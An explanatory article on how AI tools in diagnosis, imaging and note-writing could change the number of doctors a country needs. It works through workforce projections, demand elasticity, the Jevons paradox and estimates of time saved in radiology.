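# AI in diagnosis and treatment, and the number of doctors needed

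## What decides how many doctors a country employs

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does part of a doctor's work with information. It reads X-rays, scans and tissue slides, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and drafts the notes that doctors write after each visit. Many of these programs do one thing each, such as looking for signs of cancer on a breast X-ray. Newer ones include large language models, which are systems trained on text that answer questions and reason in ordinary language, and AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. Hospitals buy such tools partly to save doctors' time, which is expensive and slow to replace. Whether a health system that saves doctors' time ends up employing fewer doctors is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic fits on one line:

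N = V × h ÷ H

The number of doctors a country needs is N = V × h / H, where V is the number of cases (scans, visits or patients) in a year, h is doctor-hours per case, and H is the number of hours one doctor works in a year. If a country has 100 million visits a year, each visit takes half an hour of doctor time, and doctors work 2,000 hours a year, the visits take 50 million hours and N is 25,000. If software shortens each visit by six minutes, h falls to 0.4 and N to 20,000. If visits instead rise by half while h stays at 0.5, N rises to 37,500. If only doctors' hours change, falling to 1,600 a year, N rises to 31,250.

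The identity is true by definition, but people disagree about how much AI will change each term and whether a fall in h will itself raise V.

### Need, demand, employment and pay

The meaning of N depends on which visits V counts. If V counts the visits needed to give everyone care to a stated standard, N is the need for doctors. If it counts only the visits that patients, insurers and governments will pay for, N is close to demand, which is the number of doctors employers would hire at the going pay. Employment is the number of doctors in post. A shortfall is how far employment falls below the number that a professional body or planner estimates the country requires.

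These numbers can differ widely. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, regularly commissions forecasts from outside consultants. The latest, *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), starts from about 854,000 American doctors at work in 2021 and an estimated shortfall of 37,100. The forecasters estimated that the country would have needed 117,100 more doctors than it had if uninsured people and people outside the suburbs had used care as insured suburbanites of the same age and health do. The gap grew to 202,800 when they assumed everyone used care as insured, non-Hispanic white suburbanites do. No employer was advertising jobs for these additional doctors, but part of this unmet need would become demand if AI made care cheap enough to reach these patients.

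The number of doctors responds more slowly to a fall in demand than employment in most trades does, because it depends mostly on decisions that schools, hospitals and governments made a decade or more earlier. An American doctor needs a first degree, four years of medical school and then a residency, the supervised hospital training that lasts three to nine years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for much of this training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of places it would fund at each hospital. Congress has since loosened the cap a little through the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021, which funds 200 more places a year from 2023 to 2027, or 1,000 in all. Each trainee occupies a place for about four years, so the AAMC expects the act to produce about 250 extra doctors a year.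 States and hospitals pay for some additional places.

Suppose employers want 100 doctors at current pay but the training system has produced only 90, leaving ten vacancies. If AI reduces demand to 95, all 90 doctors still have work and the vacancies fall to five. If demand drops to 85, employers gain bargaining power. But the doctors have spent many years learning a skill that earns little elsewhere, so most would probably accept lower pay or fewer hours before leaving medicine. Training places will also keep filling as long as applicants outnumber them. The number of doctors might therefore not reflect the fall in demand for years, while vacancies, agency fees and starting salaries would change sooner. Where the state fixes pay scales, vacancies might be the only early sign.

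The American shortfall of 37,100 doctors is 4.2% of the requirement of about 891,000. By this rough measure, AI could cut doctor-hours per case by 4.2% in every specialty, with the number of cases unchanged, before the country had more doctors than the forecasters think it requires. Actual savings would be uneven, and time saved by specialists in cities would not fill a shortage of family doctors in rural counties. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projected in its *Physician Workforce* (2024) that supply in 2037 would cover 90% of demand in metropolitan areas and only 40% elsewhere.

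### Tasks and jobs

AI takes over individual tasks within the jobs that employers hire people to do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists among a physician's duties taking a history, examining the patient, updating charts, ordering tests, reviewing the results, designing a treatment plan and answering the patient's questions. An AI scribe does much of the charting and image-reading software does some of the reviewing, but neither examines the patient. Radiologists, who interpret medical images, also recommend further tests, and some perform minimally invasive procedures. This is one reason the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is a poor guide to the whole job. According to the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), a new technology may change the mix of tasks within an occupation without changing overall demand for it. That is a generalisation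 from past technologies, and it would fail for any job whose main tasks all went to software at once.

How much time an AI tool frees depends on who looks at the case afterwards. For example, if a hospital's radiologists spend six minutes on each of 1,000 chest X-rays, they spend 100 hours in all.

With assistance, the software marks suspicious areas and a radiologist still judges every image. If that cuts the reading time to five minutes per image, the pile takes 83 hours to read.

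With delegation, the software clears 300 images as plainly normal, and no doctor sees them. The radiologists read the other 700 in 70 hours, or longer if the normal images are quicker to read than the rest.

Autonomous AI makes a diagnosis or treatment decision without a clinician's review. For example, a camera in a family doctor's clinic photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, and the software's result alone determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Reading the photograph takes no doctor time, but the specialist will spend time on each patient referred.

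In the identity, assistance slightly reduces h for all cases, while delegation and autonomous AI can reduce it to zero for some. Rules on who may sign off a case therefore matter as much to doctor numbers as the accuracy of the software.

### How a workforce projection works

A decision to train more doctors takes about ten years to produce any, so governments and professional bodies pay for long-term forecasts. HRSA (2025) describes its method for physicians in detail, and the AAMC's method is much the same.

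To estimate supply, forecasters start with a national register of active doctors and remove those aged 75 and over, because the register lags behind retirements. They then add each year's new doctors. In 2022–23, 51,130 doctors finished a residency or fellowship, but many were completing a second or third programme, and HRSA counts 34,201 as new to the workforce. The AAMC counted 31,493 a year earlier. The forecasters subtract retirements, using a 2022 AAMC survey that asked 5,917 doctors when they expected to stop working. Finally, they convert the number of doctors into hours worked. From the age of 35, women work about four to six hours a week less than men in the same group of specialties, and the oldest doctors work much less than young ones.

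Retirement and shorter hours offset most of the gain from new doctors. At the AAMC's rate, 472,000 new doctors would arrive between 2021 and 2036, but in its baseline, which assumes no further growth in training places, the full-time workforce grows by only about 65,000, to 919,000. If doctors retired two years earlier or later on average, the 2036 total would fall or rise by roughly 40,000.

To project demand, the forecasters build a model population for every county, with each person's age, insurance, income and chronic illnesses, and use national surveys to estimate how many visits and hospital days such people use. Then they age the population to get V. The AAMC expects the number of Americans to grow by 8.4% between 2021 and 2036 and the number aged 75 or over to grow by 54.7%, and old people use far more care than young people. The forecasters convert V into a number of doctors by dividing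 it by a staffing ratio, the visits or hospital days per full-time doctor in the base year, which is the same as H ÷ h. The AAMC's assumptions about walk-in clinics imply that one full-time primary care doctor handles roughly 3,800 office visits a year. If the ratios stay constant, population change alone raises demand by 115,400 doctors, or 13%.

The baseline forecasts hold doctor time per case at its 2021 or 2023 level for fifteen years, and that is the quantity AI is most likely to change. Their starting point is also uncertain, because nobody observes base-year demand directly. The forecasters set it equal to supply plus any estimated shortfalls. For the AAMC, these are mainly the 22,000 or so primary care doctors and psychiatrists needed to end the officially designated shortage areas, plus published estimates for five specialties and an allowance for COVID-19. Any surplus in another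 specialty, or any unmeasured shortage, would carry through the forecast to 2036.

### What the American projections show

The AAMC projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Its forecasters ran eight supply scenarios against six demand scenarios, ranked the 48 results and reported the middle half. The range therefore reflects the assumptions they chose and has no probability attached. Half of the supply scenarios assume that training places grow by 1% a year, and without that growth, supply in 2036 would be about 41,000 lower. The AAMC's members would receive much of the money for extra places, but its projected shortage is smaller than the previous edition's 37,800 to 124,000 by 2034.

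None of the scenarios concerns AI. The report lists advances in medicine and technology among the factors it did not model, and describes the effect of new technology on physician numbers as "complex and unclear." The closest to an AI scenario is the "high use" scenario for nurse practitioners and physician associates, clinicians with shorter training who do some of the same work as doctors. In this scenario, each one beyond the number needed to maintain present staffing patterns reduces demand by 0.5 doctors in primary care, 0.6 in anaesthesia and 0.2 in surgery. This lowers demand in 2036 by 78,000 doctors, from just over a million. Cutting doctor-hours per case by about 8% across all care, with volume unchanged, would lower demand by the same amount, which is more than the full width of the published range.

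The volume of care might not stay the same. The AAMC says it cannot tell how much the extra clinicians replace doctors and how much they provide care that patients used to go without. It cites older research in which primary care patients received only 55% of the recommended chronic and preventive services. For walk-in clinics, it uses an estimate by Ashwood and colleagues that 58% of visits would not otherwise have happened. Doctors whom AI relieves of paperwork could also spend the time on care that patients would otherwise go without.

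HRSA projects a larger shortage than the AAMC does. *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) puts it at 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038. Thirteen months earlier, HRSA had projected 187,130 for 2037, and the drop of about 46,000 came from new data and revised methods. Some of the difference between HRSA and the AAMC comes from how they define full-time work. HRSA counts 40 hours a week as full time, so 36,600 hospital-based generalists become 40,710 full-time doctors, while the AAMC uses each specialty's average patient-care hours. HRSA's baseline also makes no deduction for nurse practitioners, though HRSA advises readers to allow for them. Its other main demand scenario assumes that people who now face barriers to care will use as much as everyone else, which raises the number of doctors needed. Neither scenario includes AI, although planners in Britain have begun to count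 on it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of physicians and surgeons to rise by 4%, from 862,800 in 2025 to 894,100 in 2035, with about 22,100 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. This projection is compatible with a shortage, because the Bureau's method ties employment to the supply of workers and so cannot show an overall shortage or surplus. It also expects employment of nurse practitioners to grow by 41%, faster than any other occupation. Applied to HRSA's 2024 count of nurse practitioners, that rate would add about four times as many people as the projected growth in doctors.

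The Bureau of Labor Statistics is franker about AI than the other two. Its projections, published in August 2026, assume that technology advances at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress were much faster, and it has no data from which to assign AI's productivity gains to particular industries. Even without faster progress, long-range forecasts of doctor numbers have a mixed record. The AAMC's research institute concedes in *Why health workforce projections are worth doing* that the national projections of the past two decades "have not been precisely accurate," and that policymakers have looked to technology, among other things, to solve the shortage.

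People who expect fewer doctors think that h will fall fast as software takes over reading, writing and eventually deciding, and that V cannot rise fast enough to offset this. People who expect more doctors think that an ageing population, large unmet need and cheaper detection of disease will raise V by more than enough to offset the fall in h.

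## Why saving doctors' time can raise or lower the number needed

When AI shortens each case, the effect on doctor numbers depends on how many more cases there are. Suppose AI cuts doctor-hours per case by a share s, so that h becomes (1 − s) × h, while volume grows by a share g and doctors work the same hours as before. The new number of doctors is

N′ = N × (1 + g) × (1 − s)

and it equals the old number when

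g = s ÷ (1 − s)

Break-even growth is the increase in cases needed to keep the same number of doctors busy when each case takes less of their time. It equals the rise in productivity. A doctor who spends 20% less time on each case can handle 25% more cases in a day, so the number of cases must grow by 25%. A 50% saving requires twice as many cases, and a 90% saving requires ten times as many. The required growth rises faster than the saving because each extra case also takes less of a doctor's time.

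Demand for care will grow somewhat whether or not AI makes care cheaper. The AAMC expects population change to raise demand by 13% by 2036, which would cancel a saving of about 11.5% in doctor-hours per case. Imaging has grown faster, by about 4% a year in the United States in the 2000s, according to Yee in *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds* (2009). Ten years at that rate adds 48%, almost enough to cancel a saving of a third. If the same saving arrived within five years, volume would have grown by only 22%, and the need for radiologists would be 18% lower than at the start. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, expects volume growth to exceed AI's savings over the next five years, so that the need for radiologists keeps rising, but more slowly.

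Growth of this kind can hide the effect of AI. A hospital with as many radiologists as ten years ago might employ 50% more without the software. Whether saving doctors' time itself creates enough new cases to employ more doctors depends on how people respond when care gets cheaper.

### How much a lower price must raise use

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, ε, which is the percentage rise in use when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, a fall in price from P to P′ multiplies use by (P′ ÷ P)^(−ε).

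Take the most favourable case first, in which doctors' time is the whole cost of a visit and the buyer gets the whole saving. The price then falls by the share s, and

N′ = N × (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

If the elasticity ε is 1, the extra visits cancel the saving. With a 20% saving and an elasticity of 2, visits rise by 56% and the country needs 25% more doctors. With an elasticity of 0.5, visits rise by 12% and the country needs 11% fewer.

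Doctors' time is usually only part of the price, however. A patient or insurer buying an MRI scan also pays for the machine, the technician, the building and the billing office. If doctors' time makes up a share a of the price, a saving of s lowers the price by only a × s, and the number of doctors rises only if

ε > ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − a × s)

Suppose AI saves 33% of doctors' time and that time makes up a quarter of the price of care. The price falls by about 8%, but the volume of care has to grow by 49% to keep the number of doctors needed the same. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 4.65. For small savings, the required elasticity is close to 1 divided by the share of the price that doctors' time makes up, so it is about ten when that share is a tenth.

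| Saving in doctor time per case | Break-even growth in cases | Elasticity needed if doctors' time is the whole price | If it is half the price | If it is a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 25% | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 33% | 49% | 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The threshold rises further if the hospital or the software company keeps some of the saving. In the 33% example, if only half the saving reaches the buyer, the threshold roughly doubles, to 9.5. It falls if AI also cuts the other costs. If AI cut every part of the price by a third, the threshold would return to 1.

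Measured elasticities for medical care are far below any of these numbers. The best-known estimate comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States in the 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned families to insurance plans that charged them between nothing and 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit, and compared how much care they used. The elasticity was about 0.2 (usually written −0.2, because use falls as price rises), so a 10% price cut raised use by about 2%. At that elasticity, even if the whole price of a case fell by a third, volume would rise by only 8%, and the country would need 27% fewer doctors.

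This figure is only a rough guide, because the experiment is half a century old and left out older people, who use the most care. It also measured how patients respond to what they themselves pay. If AI made a visit cheaper to provide, an insured patient with a fixed charge per visit would pay the same, and a patient whose care is free at the point of use would still pay nothing, so their response would be even weaker. But an insurer or a health ministry does see the cost, and might approve more care if each case cost less. People who pay for everything themselves, as many do in poor countries, may also respond more strongly than insured Americans did. Still, 0.2 is far below 1, let alone 4.65, so anyone who expects AI to increase the number of doctors needed has to explain it by something other than patients responding to lower prices.

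### Khullar's case and the Jevons paradox

Dhruv Khullar, a hospital doctor and health policy researcher in New York, argued in *The New England Journal of Medicine* on 29 August 2026 that in the long run AI agents could lead to "an expansion, rather than a contraction, of the clinical workforce," according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* (2026). That workforce includes nurses and other clinicians as well as doctors. Khullar accepted that AI will change clinical roles and may replace some jobs. His argument draws on the Jevons paradox, the "lump of labor" fallacy and O-ring theory.

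The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power made engines worth installing in more places, and the additional engines burned more coal than the efficiency gains saved. Khullar gives cataract surgery and joint replacement as medical examples. Many more people had these operations as they came to need less clinical effort, recovery got faster and complications became rarer. He thinks AI could do the same for other services, especially if companies price it close to what it costs to run.

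These operations became safer and quicker to recover from. Someone considering a new knee weighs the pain, the risk and the weeks off work as well as the fee, so these improvements can attract patients who would have refused the old operation even if it were free. The RAND elasticity does not capture this effect. The effect also limits how far the examples apply to AI, because software that reads a scan faster does little for the patient's recovery. A closer parallel would be AI that made a treatment safer, or let a patient get a reliable answer at home instead of spending a day at the hospital.

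More operations do not necessarily require more surgeons. If each cataract operation took surgeons a third as long, the number of operations would have to more than triple before a country needed more surgeons. Cataracts and worn joints are mostly diseases of old age, so ageing populations would have caused some of the growth in operations even without any change in technique.

Junyi Xia makes a similar point about coal in Xia, McMillan and Wang's *AI‐assisted automation will reduce the need for medical physics trainees* (2026), a debate about the physicists who plan and check radiation treatment. Xia writes that coal use rebounded, "not coal miners." The number of miners fell as each one produced more. Faster planning software does not create more cancer patients, so Xia expects departments to hire fewer physicists.

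The miners are a less convincing example than they seem, because British mining employment kept rising for about half a century after Jevons wrote. Demand for coal grew faster than output per miner, and employment fell only later. The same break-even condition applies to doctors, so the number needed could rise or fall. More scans or operations would raise it only if the increase outweighed the fall in time per case.

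### From film to digital images

Around 2000, hospitals saved radiologists a lot of time by replacing film with picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store images digitally and display them on a screen. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) cites a study in which radiologist productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch. American imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. That 60% rise is more than the 27% needed to offset the productivity gain for X-rays, but less than the 98% needed for CT.

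Both figures are less reliable than they look. Mousa places the study at Vancouver General Hospital, but the productivity numbers match the work of Luigi Lepanto, Guy Paré and colleagues. They counted chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans and spine MRIs over three 90-day periods: before the switch, just after it and a year later. They had no comparison hospital, and they measured scans per full-time radiologist, which rises whenever more scans arrive and the department does not hire. An earlier report of their work, *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (2005), gave the CT gain as 46% and noted that it coincided with the arrival of multi-slice scanners, which capture several images at once. Digital reading may therefore account for only part of the CT gain.

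Imaging grew by about 27% among Medicare patients between 2000 and 2008, less than the 60% figure. The 27% comes from compounding annual growth rates of 4.1% for 1998 to 2005 and 1.4% for 2005 to 2008, which are given in *Imaging utilization growth hits the brakes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Medicare mostly covers older people, so its patients differ from the population behind the 60% figure. CT grew much faster than imaging as a whole, from 361 scans per 1,000 Medicare patients in 2001 to 625 in 2008, according to *Study documents decline in imaging use since 2001* (Yee, 2017).

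*Effect of filmless imaging on the utilization of radiologic services* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 2000) provides the clearest evidence that faster reading contributed to the growth. It compares American veterans' hospitals between 1993 and 1996. After the Baltimore hospital gave up film, imaging examinations per outpatient visit rose by 21%. They rose by 1% at a similar hospital in Philadelphia and fell by 19% across all veterans' hospitals. Examinations per inpatient day in Baltimore rose by 82%. Veterans' hospitals pay their doctors salaries, so Baltimore's doctors had no fees to gain from ordering more scans. But Baltimore was only one hospital, and it may have changed in other ways over those three years.

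The English evidence is less clear. Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008), in *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, followed four hospital trusts, one of which installed a digital system in 2001–2. Relative to the other three, that trust then did fewer inpatient CT scans and fewer repeat outpatient X-rays. But it did more outpatient CT scans, and the odds of an inpatient having a second CT scan within 48 hours roughly doubled. One of the trusts without a digital system had an equally large increase in outpatient CT scans, so the researchers doubted that the system had caused the increase.

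Other forces were also pushing American imaging up. The Medicare analysis that Yee describes, led by the radiologist David Levin, lists better scanners, new uses such as CT of the heart's arteries, patients asking for scans and doctors' fear of lawsuits. It also lists generous fees, which led some doctors to buy scanners and refer patients to their own offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that Medicare's spending on scans in doctors' offices in 2006 ranged from $62 per patient in Vermont to $472 in Florida. Differences in reading speed could hardly explain a gap that wide. But fees don't explain all of the growth. The study AuntMinnie reported, led by Rebecca Smith-Bindman, found that imaging grew about as fast in six large health systems between 1996 and 2010 as it did elsewhere. Those systems included Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats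 its patients and so gains little from unnecessary scans.

The boom ended soon after payers acted. Congress cut Medicare's imaging fees from 2007, Medicare merged billing codes, and insurers increasingly required approval before an advanced scan. Levin's group measured imaging in relative value units, Medicare's scale for the amount of work in a service. MRI per patient rose by two-thirds between 2001 and 2008, then fell slightly by 2014, while CT rose by 72% and then by only another 6%. Hospitals did not go back to film in those years. The plateau is still compatible with the Jevons paradox, since a one-off saving should raise use only once. Most likely, digital systems made it possible to handle far more scans, and fees, new scanners and doctors' habits determined how many scans people had.

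A national survey by Mythreyi Bhargavan and colleagues, also reported by Yee, found that each full-time radiologist handled 34% more procedures in 2006–7 than in 1991–2. Only about half of the annual growth in imaging went to radiologists, and the rest went to other doctors. The survey had a 20% response rate, so these figures are rough.

### Waiting times and doctors' orders

Mousa explains the imaging boom by faster reports, not money. When hospitals went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. A scan is more useful if the result arrives while the patient is still in the building than if it arrives three days later, so doctors order it more often. Even if the halved wait had caused the whole 60% rise in imaging, the elasticity of imaging with respect to waiting time would be only about 0.7. But a wait can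 shrink by much more than the doctor time that goes into each case.

In the simplest model of a queue, if a radiologist can report 100 scans a day and 95 arrive at random times, the average time from arrival to report is 1 ÷ (100 − 95), or a fifth of a day. If software lets the radiologist report 110 a day, the average falls to 1 ÷ (110 − 95), or a fifteenth of a day. Doctor time per scan has dropped by 9% and the wait by two-thirds. The shorter wait could bring in many more scans, but only up to a point, because each new scan lengthens the queue again. When 104.5 scans arrive each day, 10% more than before, the wait is nearly back to a fifth of a day. That 10% growth also uses up all the doctor time saved by the software.

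If AI saves doctors time where long waits hold demand back, the volume of care will tend to grow until doctors are about as busy as before. The country then needs roughly the same number of doctors, and patients get more care. The number needed rises only if something else raises demand beyond what the queue was holding back. The time AI saves is most likely to go into extra care without any change in price in a health service with long waiting lists.

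Managers can also directly increase the number of patients each doctor sees. Clinicians interviewed for *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a study of AI scribes, said their employers turned the saved time into higher patient quotas. One described a job at a city clinic that came with AI tools and an expectation of at least 21 patients a day, five days a week. When each doctor sees more patients, a clinic can meet its existing demand with fewer doctors than it would otherwise need. Whether it hires more depends on whether patients are still waiting.

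Doctors also decide much of the volume of care themselves, since patients rarely order their own scans. Jens Fiehler, a German neuroradiologist who consults for several device makers, argues in Fiehler (2026), *Jevons Paradox*, that AI will make another scan seem quicker, easier and less risky, and so lower the threshold for ordering one. He expects radiologists to end up with at least as much work as now. As a precedent, he cites keyhole surgery, which led to more operations by making them easier on patients. The study he cites for this, from a single hospital, reported more gallbladder removals "with doubtful or no indications." Such operations create work for surgeons without doing patients much good, and insurers try to refuse to pay for care of this sort.

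It is unclear whether AI systems would themselves order more tests and referrals than doctors do. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), the tests and referrals that language models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices. But *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) lists cost-conscious choice of tests among the tasks at which language models reportedly beat doctors. Every extra test can lead to follow-up work.

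### New kinds of work

The "lump of labor" fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any task a machine takes over leaves less work for people. In the identity, this means assuming that V never changes. Khullar argues that AI will create new treatments, specialties and ways of delivering care, and that these will provide work for people.

*Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* (2018) describes the same process using the terms of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation displaces workers from tasks machines do better. It also lowers overall costs, which frees money for tasks machines cannot do, including new ones. The theory leaves open which effect is larger, so rejecting the fallacy shows only that the number of doctors need not fall.

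Preventive care for healthy people is a plausible source of new work for doctors. Nitzan Anav, who heads longevity medicine at the Israeli health fund Maccabi, says in The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor* (2026) that reviewing someone's history, medicines, blood tests, sleep and vaccinations takes so many doctor-hours that mainly private clinics offer it now. Anav imagines software doing this continuously for every insured person and suggesting what to do next. The service would be new to many people, but the software would do most of the work, and doctors would gain only the cases it passed on. If a million people had such a review and one in fifty then needed a half-hour appointment, that would take 10,000 doctor-hours, or five full-time doctors at 2,000 hours a year.

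Alan McMillan, Xia's opponent in that debate, thinks new techniques will need more people than this. Software has outlined organs on scans for radiation treatment since about 2010, and medical physicists have not lost their jobs, partly because treatments kept getting more complicated. Xia replies that each new treatment added manual work, and that AI agents could take over the planning and checking that new techniques used to require from people. Both descriptions fit the past, but McMillan and Xia disagree about whether people or software will do the tasks that future techniques create.

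Xia expects any contraction to show up first in unfilled posts, as it would for doctors, so hospital payrolls might not show for some time whether one is happening.

### When AI can do the remaining steps

O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, applies to work in which a failure at any step spoils the whole result. Suppose a patient's care has ten steps, and each goes right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Now suppose AI raises nine of the steps to 99% while a doctor still does the tenth. Improving the doctor's step by one percentage point would have raised the chance of overall success by 0.63 points before AI, but now raises it by 0.91 points. This makes the doctor's remaining work about 45% more valuable, which is Khullar's point when he says that automating some clinical tasks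 may raise the value of the others. He adds that high-stakes care will still need clinicians' supervision for reasons of safety and trust.

A more valuable step may earn doctors higher pay, but it does not necessarily require more doctors. If the doctor's remaining step takes a tenth of the time that all ten steps together used to take, s is 0.9, and volume has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of doctors busy. The step's greater value is a reason the job might survive, but the number of doctors still depends on V and h.

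The protection also lasts only as long as a person does the last step better than a machine. A perspective essay in the medical journal *JAMA* on 14 August 2026 concluded that AI working alone will quite possibly overtake doctors who use AI, at least in some parts of care, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Language models reportedly already outperform doctors at steps including information gathering, diagnosis, treatment recommendations and the management of chronic diseases such as diabetes, according to Medical Economics. Some of that evidence comes from simulated consultations, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a real ward or clinic.

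If AI becomes better than doctors at a step, O-ring reasoning is an argument for replacing the doctor there. If AI had a 99% success rate on each of the same ten steps, a doctor who still did one at 95% would lower the chance of overall success from 90% to 87%, and a hospital that cared only about results would give that step to AI. Doctors would keep the steps that software cannot perform, such as operating or examining an abdomen by hand, and those where patients insist on a person or the law requires one.

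## How much doctors' time AI saves in reading scans and writing notes

The number of extra cases that would keep doctors as busy as before depends on the share of their time that AI saves. Radiology has the best measurements of that share, because hospital computers record when a radiologist opens a scan and when the report goes out. Electronic medical records keep similar timestamps when a doctor writes up a visit. Researchers using these records report results from large time savings to small losses, depending on which step the software takes over and how long the doctor spends checking its output.

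### What each kind of tool does to reading time

Detection software marks the parts of an image that look suspicious. The radiologist still has to look at the whole image, check the marks and dismiss the false ones. Marks can shorten a tedious search, such as looking for small nodules in the lungs, but false ones lengthen it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which radiologists took about as long to read mammograms with the software (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds), and were slightly more accurate with it. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an AI optimist, told the news site Issue Number One, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

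Triage software moves scans with likely urgent findings to the top of the queue. Those patients get their results sooner, but the radiologist still reads the same number of scans, so h barely changes.

Some hospitals use AI as an additional reader, which adds work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on a screening service where software rechecked mammograms after the usual readings. The software flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for another look. Doctors recalled 55 of those women and found 11 more cancers. The extra checks added about 6% to the workload, although most were quick.

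Delegation saves far more per case, because no doctor reads the scans that the software clears. But if normal scans are quicker to read than others, the share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of scans cleared. For example, if software clears 40% of a department's X-rays, and those would each have taken half as long to read as the others, radiologists save 25% of their reading time.

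Report-drafting software writes a description of the findings for the radiologist to correct and sign. It can save time on nearly every scan, but the radiologist has to compare the draft with the images. If a department's radiologists stop checking the drafts carefully, they are in effect delegating the reading of scans to the software without anyone deciding that they should.

### Langlotz's estimate for radiology

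Langlotz combined these effects in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, posted in December 2025. He divided a radiologist's day into tasks, listed the AI tools that might affect each one, and estimated how much time each tool would save within five years. He often found no published measurement and used his own judgment instead.

In his breakdown, performing and interpreting studies takes 66.7% of the day. Choosing the scan settings for each patient, known as protocoling, takes 5.5%, and talking to technologists, other radiologists, referring doctors and patients takes about 11%. Personal time and miscellaneous tasks account for most of the rest. These are his main assumptions:

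| AI tool | What changes | Assumed effect | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Mammograms that need a radiologist | 50% fewer | 30–60% |
| Delegation | X-rays that need a radiologist | 40% fewer | 30–50% |
| Delegation | Other scans that need a radiologist | 3% fewer | 1–5% |
| Report drafting | Interpretation time, all scans | 20% less | 10–30% |
| Detection marks | Interpretation time, X-rays | 5% less | 0–15% |
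| Detection marks | Interpretation time, other scans | No change | 5% less to 5% more |
| Triage | Interpretation time | 1% less | 0–5% |
| Automatic protocoling | Protocoling time | 60% less | 30–70% |
| Opportunistic screening | Interpretation time, CT and X-rays | 2% more | 0–5% more |

Opportunistic screening means measuring things that radiologists do not usually report, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT done for another reason. Langlotz expects opportunistic screening to take more of radiologists' time, because they have to check and report these findings.

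Langlotz treats the effects as independent and multiplies them. For X-rays, delegation cuts interpretation time by 40%, detection marks by 5% and drafting by 20%, while the smaller effects nearly cancel out. Together they leave about 45% of the original time, a cut of 55%. The same method gives cuts of about 62% for mammograms and 26% for CT. Across all tasks, Langlotz estimates a 33% cut in radiologists' hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%.

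The result depends heavily on delegation, the change he thinks departments are most likely to resist. Setting his delegation assumptions to zero and changing nothing else lowers the overall cut to roughly 23%. Most of that comes from report drafting, for which he cites a 15% gain in productivity on X-rays. He thinks the gain would probably be larger for CT and MRI. He says his estimates are probably at the upper end, since not every hospital will adopt every tool within five years.

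### How much of the day goes on reading

In a much-quoted time study, *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals around Vancouver in the autumn of 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*.

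Langlotz averaged the same study with one that followed a single trainee neuroradiologist at an academic hospital. His category is also wider, covering performing studies as well as interpreting them, and he acknowledges that it includes procedures such as biopsies. The averaging alone cannot explain the gap. If he had used 36.4% for Vancouver, the trainee would have had to spend 97% of the day reading for the average to reach 66.7%. He must have counted much of the Vancouver radiologists' other work.

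The share of the day spent on images matters because software that reads images does not shorten a biopsy. Langlotz's assumptions imply a cut of about 40% in the time spent performing and interpreting studies. Applied only to the 36.4% of their time that the Vancouver radiologists spent on images, that saves about 15% of the day. Savings on protocoling and phone calls might bring the total to about 20%. Langlotz tested a higher interpretation share but not a lower one. Raising the share to 80% increased his estimated overall cut from 33% to 35%, and lowering it would have changed the estimate more.

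The Vancouver figures also predate much of the recent growth in CT and MRI, so radiologists today may spend more of the day reading scans than they did in 2012. The true share probably lies between the two numbers, and it likely varies a lot between a community hospital and a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely and do little else.

### Whether growth in scans would cancel the saving

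Langlotz concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose jobs because growth in imaging will more than offset the time saved, but he did not model that growth. At his central estimate of a 33% cut in time, the number of scans would have to grow by 49% to offset the saving, a demanding 8.3% a year for five years.

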